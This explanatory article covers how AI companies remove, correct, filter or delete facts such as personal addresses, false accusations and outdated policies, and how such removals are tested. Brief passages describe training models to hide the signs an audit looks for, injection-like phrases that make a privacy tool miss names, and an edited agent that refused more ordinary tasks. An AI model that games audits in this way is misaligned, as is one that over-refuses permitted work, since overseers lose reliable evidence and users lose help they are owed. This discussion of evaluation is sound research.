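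Suppose a shop has changed its closing time and its chatbot still gives the old one in 3% of answers. If 100 customers each ask once in a day, about three will get the old time and may arrive to find the shop closed, which is annoying but probably tolerable. Customers have no reason to keep asking until they get the old time.

A test of a correction should estimate the average error rate on the questions people normally ask, while a test of whether a secret was removed should estimate the chance that a persistent person ever extracts it. To keep that chance below 1% over 40 attempts, the leak rate per attempt must be under about 1 in 4,000.

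The persistent person also has to recognise the right answer. The real address stands out if the other 39 answers are refusals, but not if they are invented addresses, unless it comes up more often than the others. However, invented addresses can belong to real people, who may then get the unwelcome visit.

Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew 200 answers to each question about TOFU's forgotten authors from unlearned models with one billion parameters, then estimated how often at least one answer in a group of a given size would imply the correct answer. For the unlearning method LoUK, the figure was 4.9% for a single answer, 37.2% for 32 answers and 60.2% for 128. The formula predicts about 80% for 32 answers.

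The likely reason is that 4.9% is an average over many facts. A model may leak a few of them readily and others almost never, and repeating the question does little to extract the others. An average leak rate of 3% over 100 people's addresses could therefore mean that each address has a 3% chance of leaking per question, or that the model always reveals three addresses and never reveals the other 97. A company should report the worst cases as well as the average.

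Laboratory recovery rates also don't measure how often real leaks happen. In the same experiment, a model that had never learned about the authors scored 62.2% over 128 answers, slightly more than the LoUK model, because with enough guesses it often gave one that counted as right. Researchers also know the answer when they score an attempt, and they usually test small models on invented people. Nobody has published the rate at which strangers obtain real addresses from a commercial chatbot, which would depend on how many people try, how hard they try, and what filters are in place.

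Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it hardly grew with more attempts when they limited the model to its most probable words, and grew quickly when they let it choose from its whole vocabulary. The operator of a hosted chatbot controls this setting, but anyone who has downloaded the model can change it.

### Five kinds of fact

The table compares a private detail, a false accusation, a protected text and two kinds of outdated fact. The last column gives the mechanism that seems to fit best.

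| Fact | Who suffers | Is one recovery enough? | Who would try | If outsiders have the parameters | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | The person and their household | Usually | Someone with a motive and patience | They can try without limit and without the filter | Retraining without it, with a filter until then |
| False accusation | The person, and anyone who relies on the answer | Yes, if the reader is an employer | Hardly anyone, since people come across it by asking | Other firms' products may repeat it | A correction supplied with the question, and a narrow filter |
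| Song or article | The owner | For a long passage, perhaps | People who want a free copy, and the owner's lawyers | The owner can't stop the copying | A filter for near-copies, or retraining if the owner objects to the training |
| Old closing time or refund policy | The customer and the shop | No | Hardly anyone | It rarely matters | Retrieval |
| Old medical dose | The patient | It can be | Nobody | It rarely matters | Retrieval from a maintained source, with a professional checking |

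The address is the hardest case. A company that offers only a hosted chatbot can limit the number of questions, block addresses in answers and watch for someone who keeps asking about the same person. A company that publishes its model's parameters can't do any of this, so the address has to be out of the training data before release.

Unlearning the address afterwards carries its own risk. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that the questions a model had unlearned could be recovered using only typed questions, the model's written answers and some of the retained data. The usual measures of forgetting did not predict when this would work. The method does not require access to the model's parameters, unlike comparing them before and after the change.

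With a false accusation, the danger is a recruiter who asks one ordinary question and believes the answer. Someone who wants to spread the story that Varnholt committed fraud doesn't need to extract it from a chatbot, since they could make it up or forge a screenshot. If 200 recruiters ask about her over the years and the accusation comes up 3% of the time, about six will read it, and any of them could reject her because of it. The company will learn much more about this risk by testing questions that already contain the rumour than by testing elaborate strategic prompts.

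Yes-or-no questions need particular care. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers changed an invented fact partway through training by rewriting every sentence that contained it. The model soon stopped generating the old answer, but when asked whether the old and new answers were correct, it said yes to both. An employer who asks "Is it true that she has a fraud conviction?" might get a yes from a model that wouldn't otherwise mention the conviction.

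An output filter works better for protected text than for facts, because it can compare the answer with the actual text and block long matches. It still doesn't help an owner who objects to the training. In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) list this among several mismatches between policy goals and technical methods. They summarise a July 2025 meeting of data protection regulators and academic experts, organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The experts also noted that retraining may not stop the outputs, since an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures may still be able to draw a copyrighted character. One expert suggested paying or crediting people for their data instead.

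If a filter for copied text blocks only text from the training data, a blocked answer shows that the text was in that data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that such filters could reveal with near certainty whether a document had been in the training set. This evidence might help an author who suspects that a company trained on her novel, but it could also expose someone whose medical history was in the data.

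### When the model ignores the correction

Retrieval works well for corrections because a company can update a document in minutes. But the model may have learned the old fact from thousands of pages, and it has to follow the one new document instead.

Current models usually follow a statement in the prompt even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions on subjects such as films and books, each with a sentence that contradicted the right answer. When the sentence came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already given their own answer before seeing the sentence, Claude dropped to 85.1% and GPT-5.5 to 84.0%. A chatbot should therefore look up the correction before its first answer, because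 it is more likely to stick to its mistake if it does so only after a customer complains.

Models were less likely to change their answers when the facts concerned popular subjects. Once Llama 4 Maverick had committed to an answer, it followed a contradicting sentence 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for popular ones. *KARLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A model given deliberately altered facts used them 87.3% of the time overall, but only 77.8% of the time for the most popular subjects.

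This helps the shop, because its refund policy is not widely known. It is a bigger problem in medicine, where the outdated advice may have been standard in textbooks for twenty years. A hospital that adds the new guideline to its assistant's documents will probably have more trouble correcting advice about the best-known drugs than about rare ones, though neither study tested medical questions.

Instructions strongly affect whether a model follows a supplied document. The models Jeripity Venkata tested followed the sentence in the document almost every time when the prompt told them to answer only from the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Stating the date can help even without a document. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked at cases where an open model already held the newer fact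 but answered with the outdated one. In 61% to 81% of these cases, the model gave the newer fact when the date was placed before the question.

The shop should also remove the old policy from its document store when it adds the new one. *BlindToChange* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, describes an experiment in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the system also retrieved the current ones. The same summary describes another experiment in which corrections worked better than earlier research had suggested, but failed more often when the model's wrong answer appeared in the accompanying text. A correction about Varnholt is therefore better worded as "She has worked as a bookkeeper since 2009 and was a witness in one trial" than as "Reports that she committed fraud are false," which repeats the accusation.

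One event can also make many facts out of date at once. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model that can describe the overall change also gets the resulting details about individual wards right. Similarly, when a shop moves across town, its chatbot has to update its directions, its parking advice and the name of the nearest bus stop. A test that checks only the new address would miss errors in these other details.

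The willingness to follow a document has a cost, because in Jeripity Venkata's study the documents were false. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule about which source to trust can be right everywhere. They count correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. A fixed rule's score is then a simple average,

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where π is the share of documents that are right, S(1) is the rule's score when the document is right and S(0) its score when the document is wrong. With one of their two models, methods that generally follow the document scored 64 to 72 on right documents and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Taking +65 and −65 as round figures, a method like this would score about 64 if 99% of the documents were right, 39 if 80% were, and zero if half were.

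When a shop writes its own policies, its documents are near the top of that range, so its chatbot should follow them. A chatbot that looks Varnholt up on the open web may be much lower, particularly if the only pages about her are a gossip blog and its copies. Pham and Tran propose estimating how reliable the documents are in each product and weighing the model's own knowledge accordingly. Their method beat the alternatives on their own benchmark, but it didn't help when the model had no relevant knowledge, as is likely for a private person.

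### What deletion leaves behind

Companies often suggest keeping personal details in a document store or chat memory, where they can delete them, rather than in the model's parameters. Deleting details from a store is much easier than unlearning them, but "delete" can mean several things here too.

A retrieval system usually stores each document with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds documents whose vectors are close to the question's. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to delete 500 of 5,000 records from each of three widely used systems. In ChromaDB, searches stopped returning the deleted records, but all 500 vectors were still on the disk. The type of FAISS index tested had no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests it also kept the vectors, though the researchers could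 not extract them.

A model that turns vectors back into rough text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted biographies of real people. The reconstructions were poor as prose, and some of the places may have been lucky guesses. But the model still recovered something from nine of 50 records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the store.

A user of the chatbot can't do this. It takes access to the company's storage, for example through a dishonest employee, a badly configured server or a stolen backup. Hiding the record is enough for the shop's old refund policy, but the company has to destroy the vector too for Varnholt's address. When Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the vectors and destroyed the key, they recovered nothing. This also works for backups, as long as the key really is gone. In their tests, an ordinary database deletion left it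 recoverable.

Even then, the index may keep a trace of the deleted record. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) found that deleting a record changed which other documents came back for related questions, and that five such questions were enough to detect the change. Someone could then suspect that a record had existed, though this reveals much less than the record's contents would.

Chat memory is harder to clear because the assistant keeps both the conversations and its own notes about the user. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), deleting something from ChatGPT's memory summary does not guarantee that it is also deleted from the chat history. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that information in files and connected apps has to be deleted separately too.

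In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two users with 83 personal attributes, such as health conditions and family details, and had them chat with each assistant. They then deleted all the stored memory and asked about the attributes directly. ChatGPT still produced details in 26.7% of cases, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. The test had only two users, and the results varied a lot. When the original chats contained phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's rate fell to 1.9% and Gemini's rose to 7.9%.

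The finding about visibility may matter more, because users can't ask a company to delete something they don't know is there. On average, the memory lists that users can open showed about 21 percentage points fewer of the 83 attributes than specific questions revealed.

Deleting the message that states a fact may also not be enough, since other messages can imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations. In one type of case, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and dinner plans name the owner's spouse. After every message that stated the secret was deleted, a model given the surviving relevant records could still work out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. When the same model also picked ten more messages to delete, it could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets.

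Zhang and colleagues built every secret so that other messages would support it, so these figures are little evidence of how often real conversations have this problem. In one system, after the extra deletions, the assistant answered only about 10% of the questions through its own search, but the surviving records still supported 41% to 46% of the answers. A fact may therefore still be recoverable when the assistant fails to answer, because a different question might lead it to the records.

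Deleting everything derived from a deleted message solves this, but it also removes most summaries built from many messages. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) estimates that if users delete a share p of their messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. With 1% deleted, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and a summary based on 200 messages only 13%. The paper recommends building memories from few messages at a time. A company can use a looser rule that keeps more summaries, but the paper advises companies that do so not to claim that they have erased the derived data.

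### People who share a name

An output filter takes effect at once but can't tell apart people who share a name, which is the opposite of retrieval's weakness. After OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", the business magazine Entrepreneur asked ChatGPT about him, and it answered that the name was relatively common and could refer to several individuals. The filter had been blocking all of them. For a rare name such as Varnholt's, a filter would do little harm to others, but it would hide her real career from employers.

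Adding details to the rule, such as her town or profession, helps separate her from others with the same name. CNIL similarly suggests telling people in advance what extra information could do this. But each detail that narrows the filter also makes it easier to bypass, because the model can mention the accusation without mentioning the town. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* says blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but calls it hardly sustainable or scalable.

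The general rules that CNIL prefers to lists of names also have uneven results. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and Mireshghallah, 2025) collected more than 12,000 real names that can also pass for something else, such as a place. Models used to protect privacy often overlooked them. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude, could be four times as likely to miss such names when the surrounding text contained harmless phrases that looked like instructions. A filter would protect people with ambiguous names less than everyone else, and they would have no way of knowing.

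Filters can also get in the way of ordinary work. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a model edited finished answers to remove sensitive connections between facts. It disclosed less but refused more of the ordinary tasks, even though the researchers had told it exactly what it was allowed to reveal. A company that tests only whether its filter blocks the accusation would miss these refusals.

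### Testing a change

The experts at the 2025 roundtable advised choosing a test that suits the goal. They said a company that wants to prevent copying should check for long matching passages, while one that wants to protect a person's privacy should check whether the model reveals the facts in any wording. They also pointed out that such tests give a percentage, not a yes or no.

For a secret, the number of attempts probably matters more than most companies realise. If a chatbot leaks an address 3% of the time, 40 attempts will show no leak about three times in ten. As a rule of thumb, n attempts without a leak show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 4,000 therefore takes about 12,000 clean attempts, and even those cover only the kinds of question in the test. For the shop's closing time, 300 clean answers are enough to show that the error rate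 is below 1%.

Before release, the company should test the version that customers will use, after compression and with the product's own instructions and randomness settings. The tests should let the model write full answers, and they should include leading questions, yes-or-no questions and questions that describe the person without giving the name. The company should also check a sample of neighbouring facts for damage. If customers will train the model further, the company should train it on some harmless data and run the tests again.

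A company has no copy of its model that never learned about Varnholt, but it can estimate how one would answer by asking its model the same questions about invented bookkeepers. If the model accuses 2% of them of fraud and accuses Varnholt 2% of the time, the remaining accusations are probably general guessing. If it accuses Varnholt 10% of the time, the model still retains something specific to her.

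Developers should not see all of the test questions, because a team can train a model to pass a test without fixing the problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model on its own leaking answers and cut leakage over 128 answers to 4.1%, far below the 62.2% of the model that had never seen the facts. As with BLADE, such silence about one person could draw attention to her. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audits all 398 unlearned models released by the OpenUnlearning project and also trains models to hide the signs that the audit looks for. An outside auditor should assume that a company could produce such a model, perhaps by accident.

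After release, the company needs to rerun the tests whenever the model, its compression, the system prompt or the filter changes. When someone reports that an old fact has come back, staff should try variations of the question that produced it.

There is no settled standard for when a fact has been successfully removed or corrected. In *The AI right to unlearn*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Kolpakov finds no consensus on what counts as successful erasure. CNIL's 2026 recommendation that developers query their models with carefully chosen prompts is probably the closest thing to an official procedure, but it doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark. In November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* presented Gupta and colleagues' results as a gap between appearing to forget a fact and resisting attempts to recover it, and a standard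 would need to measure both.

### What a company can promise and a buyer can ask

A company that has retrained its model can truthfully say that it left certain documents out of training, but it can't promise that the model will never produce the same claim, since the model may infer or invent it. Gray and Smith's experts illustrated the inference with two harmless sentences, that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and that John's house is in Washington. Removing every sentence that places Lucy in Washington would leave both in the data.

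After an edit or approximate unlearning, a company can honestly claim only a test result, such as "In 12,000 attempts on 3 December, covering these kinds of question, the old answer appeared twice." Others can check that claim and the company can defend it, which is not true of "We have deleted your data from our AI." For a filter, the company should name the products it covers and add that the model itself is unchanged. For retrieval, it can promise that the model will receive the correction whenever the system recognises the subject, and state how often the model then follows it.

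Gray and Smith report that most developers were using suppression filters in July 2025, and that neither exact nor approximate unlearning was in routine use. The practice may have changed since, though the public cases give no sign of it. A buyer should therefore assume that "removed" means "filtered" until the seller shows otherwise, and ask some specific questions:

- Is the fix in the model, the application or the documents? If it's in the application, does it still work when we use the model through your API?
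- Did you test the version we'll receive, or a larger one that you compressed afterwards?
- How many attempts did you make, and what was the rate for the worst fact?
- If we train the model on our own records, who checks that the old facts stay hidden?
- Will the correction carry over to your next model? The roundtable's experts doubted that developers would handle requests in batches at each retraining, partly because they may increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one.
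- If somebody complains to us, whom do we tell, and how soon will you act?

A buyer who runs a recruitment service should insist on good answers to all of these questions, but one who wants a chatbot for a garden centre can probably ask only the first two.

### When hiding a fact is good enough

Suppression is arguably acceptable where the risk is low. Filters and retrieval are cheap, fast and easy to reverse, and they avoid the side effects of unlearning and the cost of retraining. A filter can also catch a new false claim that the model invents, which retraining cannot rule out. Nobody will work to recover an old closing time or a politician's wrong birthday, and little would happen if they did. One of the experts at the roundtable warned that constraining these systems too tightly would make them less useful.

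The reply is that the person concerned can't check whether the fact is gone. Varnholt can type a few questions into a chat window, but a clean answer from a filtered model looks the same as one from a model without the fact. She can't run 12,000 attempts, doesn't know which version she is testing, and won't hear when the company changes it. The company also decides that the risk is low, although she bears it. It might see an old address as trivial when she has moved to get away from someone.

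The company could answer part of this objection by giving her the test results, including the questions, number of attempts, date and products covered, and by repeating the test for each new version. It could also let a regulator or independent auditor ask the model their own questions. This would cost far less than retraining and would probably be enough for most corrections. For a home address, she would still have to trust that nobody will find a question the auditor missed or get hold of the parameters without the filter.
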